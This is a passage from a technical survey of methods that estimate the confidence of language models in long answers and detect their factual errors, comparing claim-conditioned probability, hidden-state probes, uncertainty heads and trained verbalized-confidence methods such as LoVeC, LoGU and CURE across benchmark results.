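The context given to the entailment model mattered most. In the standard version, the model compares only the claim's own words up to the one being evaluated, such as "studied sculpture" and "studied carving". Giving it the whole sentence up to that word lowered AUROC to 0.59, because the two texts then shared so many words that the model too often classified them as entailing each other. With no context, AUROC was 0.64.

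Treating function words like any other word lowered it to 0.63. Replacing the product of word scores with their minimum gave 0.64, and averaging gave 0.65, but these differences are within the reported margins of about 0.03. An entailment model with 22 million parameters did as well as one with 350 million.

The small entailment model added 3% to the time needed to generate and score a biography, and the large one added about 8%. These figures exclude splitting and matching, which both need another language model.

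### Later comparisons

CCP has performed fairly well compared with other methods that need no training. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, tested it on texts by Mistral 7B about eight kinds of subject, using labels from GPT-4o. It was the best untrained method, or tied for best, on all eight. For detecting false claims in biographies, it had an AUPRC of 0.50, compared with 0.42 for average token entropy and 0.29 for guessing. On books, CCP and average token entropy both scored 0.17, compared with 0.11 for guessing.

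Dentan and colleagues also found CCP the most accurate of five methods, on answers that four small open models gave to factual questions in English, French, Spanish and German. CCP had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.74 for token entropy and 0.73 to 0.75 for other token scores. The answers averaged 25 tokens, so the result is only limited evidence about long text. The team also dropped every answer on which its two automatic labellers disagreed, and those answers tended to be longer and more ambiguous.

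Even under these conditions, CCP missed most errors when false alarms had to be rare. At a threshold where 80% of its flags were correct, it caught 23.5% of the false claims. It did better in English than in the other three languages, which Dentan and colleagues attribute to the entailment model being trained mainly on English.

CCP's running time was far worse than in 2024, at 124% of the time taken to generate the answers, compared with 0.3% for the simplest token scores. The two teams used different hardware and software, and faster generation makes the same number of entailment checks a larger share of the total time.

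Yeh and colleagues tested CCP on 157 biographies, using FActScore's labels transferred to individual words and phrases. CCP did no better than plain token probability, with an AUROC of 0.57 for both. This is weak evidence against CCP, because ChatGPT wrote the biographies but Llama-3-8B supplied the probabilities. Fadeeva and colleagues had warned against this kind of substitution, because the alternatives then show what Llama would have written rather than ChatGPT's uncertainty.

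None of these tests included entailment scores from sampled answers, so they can't show how much accuracy is lost by scoring a single text. Vashurin and colleagues compared the two approaches on whole answers. On answers longer than 210 characters, CCP had a PRR of 0.36, better than sequence probability at 0.26 but below semantic entropy at 0.44. On answers of one or two characters, sequence probability had a PRR of 0.71 and CCP 0.59. This fits the idea behind CCP, since a very short answer leaves little room for variation in wording or topic.

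### Weighting tokens by importance

Other methods keep the raw probabilities but give some tokens more weight. SAR (Shifting Attention to Relevance) deletes a token, measures how much the meaning of the sentence changes, and multiplies the token's negative log probability by that change. Yeh and colleagues found that this works badly for multi-word names. Deleting either "Santa" or "Cruz" from a sentence about Santa Cruz hardly changes the measured meaning, so neither word gets much weight.

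Focus scores only keywords, such as names and numbers. To each keyword's own uncertainty it adds uncertainty from earlier tokens, weighted by how strongly the model's attention links them:

score(token) = own uncertainty + 0.9 × attention-weighted average of earlier scores

A doubtful club name early in a sentence therefore lowers confidence in the transfer date that follows. In the same test, Focus had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for SAR. Part of Focus's lead probably comes from its keyword filter, because the test also counted words like "he" and "on", which were always labelled correct.

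Token weights can also be learned. Bakman and colleagues compared MARS, which weights tokens by their importance to the answer, with LARS, a small network trained on labelled answers. They applied thresholds tuned on maths problems to trivia answers by GPT-4o-mini. The share of errors caught differed from its target by an average of 0.04 for MARS and 0.29 for LARS, so the trained method's threshold may need resetting for each new task.

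### Replacing the entailment model

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) keeps CCP's central idea but replaces the entailment model with word statistics from Wikipedia. For each token, the method lists the few tokens that most often appear directly before or after it. Two candidates with many neighbours in common can usually replace each other, as "699" and "499" can in a price, so the method treats them as contradicting. "An" and "the" have different neighbours, so a choice between them has little effect on the uncertainty estimate.

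The final score is an entropy that is high only if the model spreads its probability over several tokens that contradict one another. The method could mistake synonyms for contradictory words, since both appear in similar places. In a check on 100 pairs of synonyms and 100 pairs of other related words, it rated the synonyms as less contradictory.

The test covered 9,359 hand-labelled claims by 16 models. CCP had the highest overall AUROC, but the new method had higher average precision over the first 20% of false claims caught, at 0.78 compared with 0.69 for CCP. The new method added 5.6% to generation time on a CPU, while a version of CCP with similar accuracy added 46% on a GPU.

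The neighbour lists themselves contribute less than these figures suggest. Adding them to entropy raised its AUPRC from 0.45 to about 0.48. The team also chose its settings on the same claims, although the trade-off between speed and accuracy was similar on a larger, automatically labelled set.

### Learning the score from labelled claims

The largest improvement came from training on labelled claims. Shelmanov and colleagues built "uncertainty heads", small networks that take as input the probabilities of the top tokens and the model's attention to the few tokens before each word. They trained one for each language model on biographies that GPT-4o had labelled, which cost about $100 per model.

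For Mistral 7B, the head achieved an AUPRC of 0.66 on biographies, compared with 0.50 for CCP. On seven subjects outside its training data, it scored 0.34 to 0.56, compared with 0.17 to 0.38 for CCP. It added only 5% to running time. A head trained on English biographies generated by Gemma 2 9B also beat CCP in Russian, Chinese and German. Since GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test claims, some of the gain may come from the head learning GPT-4o's mistakes.

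Uncertainty heads and Focus both use attention weights, which can be unavailable in practice. Dentan and colleagues left Focus out of their tests because FlashAttention, a widely used technique for faster generation, doesn't provide these weights. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a trained alternative that measures how unusual each token's internal representation is. The method beat earlier ones at checking claims, but it was somewhat less accurate on data unlike its training set.

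### What token probabilities can't reveal

CCP needs the probabilities of words that the model did not choose, which rules it out for the many commercial models that withhold them.

Its scores are also hard to read as probabilities. Fadeeva and colleagues did not test calibration, and multiplying word scores tends to make longer claims look less certain.

Like sampling, CCP misses errors that the model has learned firmly, because any contradicting word gets little probability. In the 2024 tests, CCP assigned a confidence of 0.82 to the claim that Stephen Hawking showed an early aptitude for science. The annotators marked the claim false because Wikipedia describes him as initially unsuccessful at school.

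## Entity probes: detecting false names and dates as text is written

CCP can't score a claim until another language model has split the text into claims and matched each claim to its words. In 2025 Obeso and colleagues avoided both steps by scoring entities, such as names, dates, quantities and citations. An entity is a run of tokens with exact boundaries in the original text, so a program can score it as the model writes. In the Ellin passage, a program could highlight "Paris" before the model had finished the sentence.

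### Collecting and labelling entities

The training data had to contain many entities, some of them false. LongFact's prompts often produced vague answers, so the team built a prompt set about ten times larger, called LongFact++. It has 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics, 500 requests for biographies, about 1,000 requests for text with references and 500 questions about landmark American court cases. The team chose landmark cases because models often refused to discuss obscure ones, and a refusal contains little to learn from.

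Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The last two count as false, so a true detail that the search couldn't confirm is labelled false in the probe's training data. Claude occasionally labelled words that weren't in the answer, so a program discarded any label whose text didn't match the original exactly.

### A probe that reads one layer

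At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

score(token) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the token's hidden state, w and b are learned, and σ is the logistic function. A higher score means the token is more likely to belong to a false entity, so claim confidence would be 1 minus the score. Obeso and colleagues placed the probe 95% of the way through the model, at layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The model computes the hidden states anyway, so the probe adds almost no running time.

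A second version also trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights added to the layers before the probe. The adapters can change the hidden states to make false entities easier to detect, but they can also change what the model writes.

An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. The team designed the training loss around this rule because a labelled span is often longer than the error inside it. If the text has "born in 2002" for someone born in 2001, only the last token, "02", is wrong. Suppose the probe gives the four tokens scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90. Cross-entropy, the usual penalty, is −ln(score) for a false item and −ln(1 − score) for a true one.

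| If the span is | Average penalty over the four tokens | Penalty on the highest score only |
|---|---|---|
| False | 2.10 | 0.11 |
| True | 0.63 | 2.30 |

The average penalizes the probe for giving "born" and "in" low scores, although nothing is wrong with those words. The second penalty is small if at least one token in a false span scores high, but in a true span it requires every token to score low. The full loss mixes the two:

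loss = (1 − ω) × token penalties + ω × highest-score penalties

During training, ω starts at 0, so that the probe learns from every token, and then rises to 1. In the first term, each token inside a labelled span has ten times the weight of a token outside, and the tokens outside are far more numerous.

### Results on long answers, medicine and maths

The team trained the Llama-3.3-70B probes on about 25,000 labelled answers, most of them long, from five models. The table gives AUROC and the share of false items the detector catches when it wrongly flags 10% of the true ones.

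| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 (39%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.90 (72%) |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.60 (26%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.91 (71%) |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 (55%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.98 (95%) |
| MATH (maths problems) | 0.79 (40%) | 0.86 (69%) | 0.88 (65%) |

The medical result is the most encouraging, because the probes did as well on HealthBench as on LongFact even though the training set contained no HealthBench answers. The maths result is surprising, since the probes were trained on entities and the solutions contain hardly any. In the maths test, the detector used the highest token score in the whole solution to predict whether the final answer was right.

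Obeso and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to long text by cutting the answer off just before each entity, sampling ten short continuations and measuring how much their meanings differed. This meant that a change of topic also counted as disagreement. The comparison did not include scoring claims by their support from sampled texts, the strongest untrained method in the 2026 tests by Bouchard and colleagues, so it doesn't show how far probes are ahead of sampling methods in general.

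Asking each model whether a sentence from its own answer contained a hallucination worked no better. AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and training the models on thousands of labelled examples of this task barely helped. The hidden states therefore seem to contain information that the models don't use when they judge their own sentences.

### The side effects of adapters

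The adapters in the results table came from a setting that can damage the model's writing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same setting lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 71% to 67%. GPT-4.1 preferred the altered model's answers to the original's in only 34% of comparisons.

Obeso and colleagues largely removed the damage by penalizing the adapters for changing the model's next-token probabilities. With this penalty at a suitable strength, Llama-3.1-8B scored 71% on MMLU and won 53% of comparisons, while AUROC stayed at 0.89. The linear probe, which doesn't change the model, had an AUROC of 0.85. Another option is to generate the text with the original model and run a copy with adapters over it, which takes extra computation.

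### What the error rates mean for a text with 100 entities

Suppose an answer contains 100 entities, 10 of them false, and the detector flags 70% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entities | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| True entities | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

A reader who checks all 16 flagged entities will find seven errors, compared with one or two among 16 entities picked at random. Of the unflagged entities, 3.6% are false, compared with 10% of all entities. The flags are useful for directing a fact-checker, but more than half of them are wrong, so they're a poor basis for deleting text automatically. If only 2 of the 100 entities were false, one or two of about 11 flags would be right.

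Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop Llama-3.3-70B mid-answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they replaced the answer with "I don't know" if any token scored above 0.5. Accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 28% to 50%, but the share it answered fell from 76% to 19%. Out of every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 10 and correct ones from 21 to 10. The team considers this trade-off too severe for practical use.

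These figures don't measure calibration, and the heavier weight on labelled tokens could distort the values of the scores.

The evaluation also gave the probe an advantage it wouldn't have in use, because Claude had already marked where each entity began and ended. High scores on the words between entities didn't count as false alarms. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a system that finds the boundaries itself. One probe predicts whether a token belongs to the same entity as the token before it, and a second classifies the completed entity. Further probes grade the model's corrections and retractions, and the scores serve as rewards in training.

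### False relations between real things

Many factual errors involve no invented entity. For example, the claim that Ellin studied sculpture in Paris is false, although Paris is a real city. The labelling instructions cover some of these errors by requiring an entity to be correct in its sentence, so Claude could label "Paris" false. But if Ellin had taught sculpture in Paris instead of studying it, the verb would be wrong but every name and date would be correct.

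When Claude couldn't attribute an error to one entity, it sometimes labelled a longer phrase. Half of the labelled spans in Llama-3.1-8B's answers to LongFact++ had five tokens or fewer, but one was "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". The senator and the Senate are both real, so the possible error is in the claim about them. Labelling whole phrases captures errors that labelling only names and dates would miss, but it loses the exact boundaries that were the main reason for choosing entities.

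HalluEntity, Yeh and colleagues' set of 157 ChatGPT biographies, suggests how much a detector limited to names and dates could miss. They used "entity" for any meaningful unit, including "strategic thinking", and had GPT-4o transfer FActScore's labels to 18,785 such units before checking the results by hand. About 74% of the words were outside named entities, which here include dates and numbers, and 18% of those outside words were in false units. The rate inside named entities was nearly twice as high, but more than half of the words in false units were still outside them, because named entities made up only about a quarter of the words.

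### Uncertainty heads and nonlinear probes

The uncertainty heads built by Shelmanov and colleagues score whole claims, so they can detect a false relation, but they need a splitter to divide the text into claims. Each head is a small transformer with about 10 million parameters. A marker identifies the tokens that express the claim, and the head averages its output over them. The team also released heads that score individual tokens and don't need a list of claims.

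Shelmanov and colleagues found that hidden states were a worse input than attention and probabilities. In validation tests on biographies generated by Mistral 7B, AUPRC fell from 0.64 to 0.58 when a head received only hidden states. Heads that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while those using attention could train for ten passes without overfitting.

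This seems to conflict with the strong results of entity probes, which use only hidden states. The difference is likely due in part to training data, since the heads were trained on 3,300 biography prompts and the entity probes on a much wider range of subjects. Hidden states contain a lot of information about the topic, which a network trained only on biographies can wrongly treat as a sign of error. A linear probe also has far fewer weights, which makes it less prone to overfitting. Neither team compared the two designs on the same data.

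In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network that can learn nonlinear patterns. On LongFact answers by Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but the share of false tokens caught at a 10% false-alarm rate rose only from 69% to 70%. On medical answers, AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.95.

These figures aren't comparable with those of Obeso and colleagues, because Liang and Wang scored every token separately. Liang and Wang's accuracy column matches their AUROC column to four decimal places, although the two are different measures, so at least one column must be wrong. The December 2025 results are therefore weak evidence that a more complex probe is worth using.

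### Scoring tokens, spans and characters

The unit of scoring can change a detector's score as much as the detection method does. Suppose a detector catches a false name of five tokens and misses a false year of one token. It finds half of the false entities but five-sixths of the false tokens. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses token-level precision, recall and F1 as its main measures, which give long spans more weight.

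Mu-SHROOM, a public competition in 2025, scored systems by character instead. Annotators read answers by 38 models in 14 languages and highlighted the smallest stretch of text that would need editing or deleting (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025, *SemEval-2025 Task 3*). The main measure was intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters marked by both the system and most annotators, divided by the number marked by either. If the annotators mark "1952" and a system marks "in 1952", IoU is only 4/7, or 0.57, even though the system found the error.

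The competition attracted 43 teams. The best system reached an IoU of 0.65 in English and 0.78 in Italian, while the averages across teams were 0.40 and 0.51. Human annotators also often disagreed about where an error was. The overlap between their annotations on the test answers was 0.87 in Italian but 0.49 in English, partly because more people annotated each English answer.

A second measure correlated each system's character scores with the share of annotators who had marked each character. The Spanish winner had an IoU of 0.53 but a correlation of 0.01, so only its yes-or-no marks were useful. One English entry had the opposite problem, with a correlation of 0.42 and an IoU of 0.03.

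Many of the leading teams in SemEval-2025 Task 3 looked facts up instead of estimating the model's uncertainty. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes the most consistent team's system, which retrieved relevant text, used a language model to find the errors and then mapped them to spans. It finished in the top three in 11 languages. The results are also weak evidence about performance on reports or biographies, because each prompt was a factual question with a definite answer, and the organizers mostly chose answers that seemed to contain errors.

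HalluEntity is closer to ordinary long text, since only 15% of its units are false. Yeh and colleagues tested five untrained scores on it with Llama-3-8B. The best, Focus, caught 66% of the false units at its best threshold, but about five in eight of its flags were wrong. All five scores did poorly on the biographies with the fewest errors, and they tended to flag names just because names are hard to predict.

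In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (October 2026), Gupta and Buscaldi trained several kinds of network to find the exact token at which an error begins, using the hidden states of three small models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. For SmolLM2, where about one token in 40 started an error, their main design had an AUROC of 0.90 but an AUPRC of only 0.36, compared with 0.02 expected from guessing. No network achieved an F1 above 0.35 for any of the three models.

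Labels for whole answers take much less work to produce than labels for spans. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) studies detectors that take the highest token score in a response and are trained with a single label per response. For LongFact, those labels depended on GPT-5 mini's own knowledge. It labeled 13% of Llama-3.3-70B's retained answers as containing a hallucination with a limit of 256 tokens, but only 5% with a limit of 1,024. Longer answers have more room for errors, so the drop suggests that the labels missed many errors.

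### Does the probe read uncertainty or knowledge?

A probe could detect the model's uncertainty as it writes, or it could draw on what the model has learned about the world. Obeso and colleagues tested which by giving each of five open models, all from 2024 or January 2025, text that the others had written. Each model had a probe with adapters, trained only on that model's own answers.

AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when the probe was applied to a model reading another model's text. The reading model has no access to the writing model's internal states, so most of the signal can't be specific to the model that wrote the text. The probe may still be detecting the reading model's own uncertainty, such as the low probability it assigns to an unlikely name.

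Probes on larger models did better on text from every model, and text from larger models was harder for every probe to judge. Both patterns suggest that a probe's performance depends on which facts its underlying model has learned, since a small model may not have learned some of the true facts in a larger model's text. However, larger models also had larger adapters, which may explain part of their advantage.

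In HalluEntity, by contrast, the size of the reading model hardly mattered. Yeh and colleagues had 17 models read biographies written by ChatGPT and used the models' token probabilities to score the text. Moving to a larger model in the same family usually changed the results by less than 0.01. If adapters don't fully explain the difference between the two studies, hidden states contain knowledge that token probabilities don't reflect.

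Gupta and Buscaldi's findings complicate this account. They also had one model read another's text, and the reading model sometimes located the start of an error at least as well as the model that generated the text, even when the reading model was smaller. Greater knowledge can't easily explain that. But all their models were small, and one of the three test sets contained only 57 false spans, so this is weaker evidence than the results from the five larger models.

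The probe may also have learned which kinds of statement tend to be false. In HalluEntity, 36% of numbers were in false units, compared with 13% of people's names, so a detector given only the type of word would do better than chance. Type can't be the whole explanation, because Obeso and colleagues found similar AUROCs within each common type of entity. Obscurity is a subtler cue. Claude's label for unconfirmed details made obscure entities more likely to count as false, and any model that reads the text might detect that they are obscure.

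A linear probe has too few weights to store many facts, so any knowledge it uses must already be in the model's hidden states. In Tan and colleagues' tests on short answers, probes still worked fairly well on errors that a model repeated in every sample, which suggests that probes detect more than uncertainty.

The probe's score is therefore best understood as a trained estimate of whether an entity is false, based partly on the reading model's knowledge, rather than as the writing model's confidence. This means an open model with a probe could check text from a commercial service that reveals neither token probabilities nor hidden states. But Obeso and colleagues tested only open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and their results suggest that a small reading model would do worse on text from a much more capable writing model.

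## LoVeC: training a model to state its confidence as it writes

Probes need a model's hidden states, and CCP needs the probabilities of words the model didn't output. A confidence score that the model writes into its answer needs neither, and both readers and programs can read it from the text. Models not trained to produce these scores do it badly, and several teams have tried to train them to do better.

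### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to show the model a claim and ask how likely it is to be true. In the 2026 comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, these stated confidences ranked claims less accurately than support from sampled texts did. The question-based scores did better than stated confidence only on biographies written by Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-4o.

The stated confidence values themselves carried little information. On biographies, GPT-4o's had the lowest ECE of the five models (0.09), but their Brier score was 0.20. Giving every claim a confidence of 0.79, the share of GPT-4o's claims that were true, would have produced a better score of 0.16. Stated confidence didn't clearly beat the equivalent constant for any of the five models.

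One reason is that stated confidences cluster at high values. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had three small open models answer maths questions and state a confidence each time. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and most wrong answers got high values too. If nearly every claim gets 0.90 or 0.95, no threshold can separate many of the false claims from the true ones.

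### A score after every sentence

In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence, with 10 meaning very likely correct. The name stands for long-form verbalized confidence. The first author, Caiqi Zhang, had also led the work on LUQ.

Scoring whole sentences loses some detail. Ellin's second sentence is half true, so its ideal score is about 5. But a reader who sees a 5 can't tell whether half of the sentence is wrong or the model is unsure about all of it.

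Training needs a factuality rating for every sentence. A language model reads evidence about the subject and rates each sentence from 0 to 10. The model being trained first learns the format by imitating answers tagged with these ratings. Reinforcement learning then improves the scores, using a reward based on this quantity:

f × ln c + (1 − f) × ln(1 − c)

Here c is the stated confidence and f is the factuality rating, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For any given f, the quantity is highest when c equals f. The published code rescales it so that a perfect match earns 10, raises the result to the power 1.5 and adds up to 1.5 points for a correct sentence. For sentences that are wholly true or wholly false, this gives:

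| Stated confidence | Log term if true | Reward if true | Log term if false | Reward if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 28.5 | −0.69 | 27.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 32.4 | −2.30 | 17.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 33.1 | −13.8 | −31.6 |

Raising the confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 gains 3.9 points if the sentence is true and loses 9.8 if it is false. The increase therefore gains points on average only if the sentence has at least a 71% chance of being true. With the log term alone, the threshold would be 73%, so the power of 1.5 slightly encourages overconfidence. Raising the confidence from 0.9 to 1.0 gains points on average only if the chance is above 98%.

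### Why not just imitate good scores?

Imitation treats the labelled score as the only correct token, so if the label is 8, then 7 and 0 are equally wrong. Reinforcement learning rewards 7 almost as much as 8. Zhang and colleagues also argue that imitation only attaches scores to fixed text, while reinforcement learning can adjust a sentence and its score together.

The paper illustrates the difference with a false sentence about the AI model MiniGPT-4. After reinforcement learning with the reward above, the most likely scores for that sentence were 2, 3, 4 and 5, in that order, and 10 was the least likely of the eleven possible scores. After imitation alone, the most likely score was 0, followed by 10.

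The team tried two kinds of reinforcement learning. The on-policy version uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model writes several tagged answers to each prompt. A frozen copy of the original model rates the sentences against the evidence, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

The off-policy version uses DPO (direct preference optimization) and answers collected in advance. GPT-4o rates each sentence, and a program makes two copies of the answer, one tagged with GPT-4o's ratings and one with random wrong scores. The model learns to prefer the copy with GPT-4o's ratings. The sentences are identical in both copies, so the model can learn only from the scores. This version takes fewer resources to train because it needs no fact-checking during training.

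### Better calibrated than LUQ, but not much better at ranking

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both from 2024, on most of WildHallu, a set of 7,919 subjects mentioned in conversations with chatbots. They tested the models on the rest of WildHallu and on two sets the models hadn't trained on: FActScore's 183 biography subjects and the long-form version of PopQA.

In the main comparison, every method scored the same fixed text. For Llama-3-8B, the table lists the rank correlation between confidence and factuality, followed by a version of ECE adapted to graded labels.

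| Method | WildHallu | Biographies | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model for a score | 0.13, 0.22 | 0.11, 0.25 | 0.18, 0.22 |
| LUQ | 0.57, 0.22 | 0.64, 0.30 | 0.63, 0.23 |
| LoVeC, imitation only | 0.51, 0.15 | 0.56, 0.26 | 0.53, 0.26 |
| LoVeC, GRPO | 0.57, 0.03 | 0.65, 0.04 | 0.63, 0.06 |
| LoVeC, DPO | 0.60, 0.05 | 0.66, 0.07 | 0.63, 0.02 |

LoVeC ranked sentences about as well as LUQ and was far better calibrated. The calibration comparison is a little unfair to LUQ, because LoVeC was trained on thousands of labelled answers and LUQ's scores were raw. Adjusting LUQ's scores on a labelled sample might have reduced the difference considerably. The team also left out methods that score atomic claims, including the entailment rule that did best in the 2026 comparison.

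The good calibration mostly carried over to the new datasets, but on PopQA the GRPO version of Gemma-2-9B had an ECE of 0.18, slightly worse than LUQ's 0.15. On short trivia questions, the DPO version of Llama-3-8B had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for agreement between samples and 0.86 for a method trained on the same trivia dataset.

LoVeC's clearest advantage is speed. It was about 20 times faster than LUQ because it doesn't sample extra answers. The two methods seem to detect different errors. Averaging their scores raised the rank correlation on Llama-3-8B's biographies from 0.67 for LoVeC alone to 0.73, but it also raised ECE from 0.06 to 0.18.

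GPT-4o rated factuality for these tests. On 312 sentences, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average of two human annotators' ratings, which correlated with each other at 0.91.

In one printed example, an answer about an autoimmune disorder called stiff person syndrome, the DPO version gave a score of 2 to the false statement that doctors treat the disorder with antibiotics. In another, an answer about a 1993 US Supreme Court case, it gave a score of 8 to the false statement that, under the ruling, a panel of scientific advisors evaluates expert evidence. The last sentence of the same answer, which received a 10, correctly states that the trial judge does this.

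### Rewarding text that helps a reader forecast

LoVeC keeps its scores outside the sentences, where a program can easily read them. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) instead trained Llama 2 7B to express confidence in the prose itself, with phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence".

They define calibration through the reader. A model is linguistically calibrated if someone who relies on its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. The reward is therefore the logarithm of the probability that a reader gives to the correct answer after reading the paragraph:

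reward = ln P(reader's forecast for the correct answer)

Suppose the question is where Ellin studied, and the correct answer is Oslo. If the simulated reader puts 90% on Paris and 5% on Oslo after reading the paragraph, the reward is ln 0.05, or about −3.0. If the reader puts 60% on Paris and 30% on Oslo, the reward rises to about −1.2, even though the reader still thinks Paris is more likely. A paragraph that never mentions Oslo gets the lowest reward, because the reader gives no probability to answers missing from the text.

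Training has two stages. First, the original model writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model merges them into one summary whose confidence statements reflect how often each claim appeared. Llama 2 learns to imitate these summaries, so that it can express this confidence in one pass, without repeated sampling. In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains the model on the forecasting reward, using small language models in place of the reader.

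Band and colleagues compared the resulting model with a version of Llama 2 trained only to give correct answers. Readers of the linguistically calibrated text made better calibrated forecasts, with similar or better accuracy. This held for human readers on trivia, and for simulated readers on trivia, science exam questions and biomedical questions. All the training questions were trivia, so the science and biomedical results are good evidence of transfer.

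The method also transferred to biographies of 500 people, where Claude 2 converted each confidence phrase into a number and checked the claims. ECE was lower and accuracy was higher than for the model trained only on correctness. But each training reward depended on one question about a paragraph, so most of the paragraph's claims received no direct feedback.

### Admitting which details are uncertain

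*LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler signal with no degrees of confidence. The generated text either states a detail or expresses uncertainty about it, as in "I am not sure when Mara Ellin was born."

To build training data, GPT-4o splits a model's answer into claims and checks each one. It rewrites some of the false claims as admissions of uncertainty, keeps the true claims and joins everything into a new answer. The model is first trained to imitate these answers. DPO then trains it on three versions of each answer, teaching it to prefer the corrected version to the original, and the original to a version that expresses uncertainty about true claims and states false ones as fact.

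On biographies, this raised the share of stated claims that were true from 39% to 65% for Mistral-7B and from 52% to 71% for Llama-3-8B. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions not used in training, the share rose from 71% to 84% for Mistral and from 78% to 87% for Llama. People found the answers most helpful when the target share of uncertain statements in the training data was about 20%, and less helpful and less fluent when it was 60%.

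### CURE: scoring claims before writing the answer

In April 2026, *Think Through Uncertainty* introduced CURE, in which the model reasons about the question, lists the atomic claims it could make and states its confidence in each. It then writes the answer using only the claims at or above a confidence threshold, set at 0.8 in the main experiments. In the Ellin passage, this threshold would keep the true claims about her nationality, profession and birthplace, but leave out the correct birth year along with the two false claims.

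Training has three stages:

1. The model imitates examples in this format, with confidences corrected using VeriScore's labels. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the reasoning.
2. DPO improves the confidences. The two versions of each example contain the same claims, but one has corrected confidences.
3. GRPO improves the claims. Each claim earns 1 − 0.6 if true and 0 − 0.6 if false, so adding a claim pays only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. The reward skips the confidence tokens, to avoid undoing the second stage.

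The table shows the share of claims that were true, followed by AUROC, for Llama-3.1-8B. Token probabilities supplied the untrained model's confidences.

| Training so far | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5%, 0.59 | 45.7%, 0.69 |
| Imitation | 85.1%, 0.66 | 51.5%, 0.62 |
| With reinforcement learning for format and relevance | 83.7%, 0.60 | 49.2%, 0.62 |
| With confidence training | 89.8%, 0.66 | 64.7%, 0.69 |
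| With accuracy training | 90.2%, 0.67 | 65.9%, 0.68 |

On biographies, about three-quarters of the improvement in accuracy came from confidence training, even though that stage compares versions with identical claims. Better confidence estimates probably helped the threshold remove more false claims. AUROC on biographies was still slightly lower than that of the untrained model's token probabilities, and ECE was worse, at 0.19 compared with 0.12.

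Withholding claims also reduces coverage. CURE measured this on FactRBench, which lists facts that a good answer should contain. Raising the threshold made answers more accurate, but they left out more of these facts. Raising the penalty per claim from 0.6 to 1.0 during training also made the model too cautious. At the standard setting, coverage remained competitive with the untrained model's.

CURE also worked on Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from 2025. It raised the model's AUROC from 0.51 to 0.66 on FactBench, a set of prompts that tend to produce errors, and from 0.51 to 0.67 on biographies.

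### Better self-knowledge or more caution?

A model can become more accurate by recognizing its own errors or by making fewer and vaguer claims. LoVeC's test on fixed text rules out the second explanation because the model can't change the sentences it scores. Its rank correlation on biographies still rose from 0.11 to about 0.65, so the scores improved. When the models wrote freely about WildHallu's subjects, their answers stayed at 131 to 134 words and average factuality hardly changed.

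Some of LoVeC's improvement may come from judging the subject as a whole instead of each sentence. When Zhang and colleagues hid the scores of earlier sentences, the GRPO version's rank correlation on WildHallu fell from 0.57 to 0.43. This suggests the model partly bases each score on the previous ones, although hiding them also made the input unlike anything in training.

Linguistic calibration made the text vaguer. Band and colleagues were surprised that, even before reinforcement learning, their model was more accurate on biographies than one trained for accuracy. They attributed this to their model's less precise claims. In an example about the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the comparison model gives five specific years. The linguistically calibrated model gives none, and applies the word "certain" to the claim that he had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars.

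LoGU reduced the number of true claims as well as false ones. These are the average numbers per answer for Mistral-7B:

| Dataset | True claims, before and after | False claims, before and after | Admissions of uncertainty after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 |
| WildHallu | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 |
| LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 |

The trade-off was good on biographies, which lost about 21 false claims and 5 true ones. On LongFact, where most claims were already true, the answers lost 6.6 true claims and only 2.5 false ones. The biographies contained just 6.3 admissions of uncertainty, so most of the false claims were removed without any note that something was missing.

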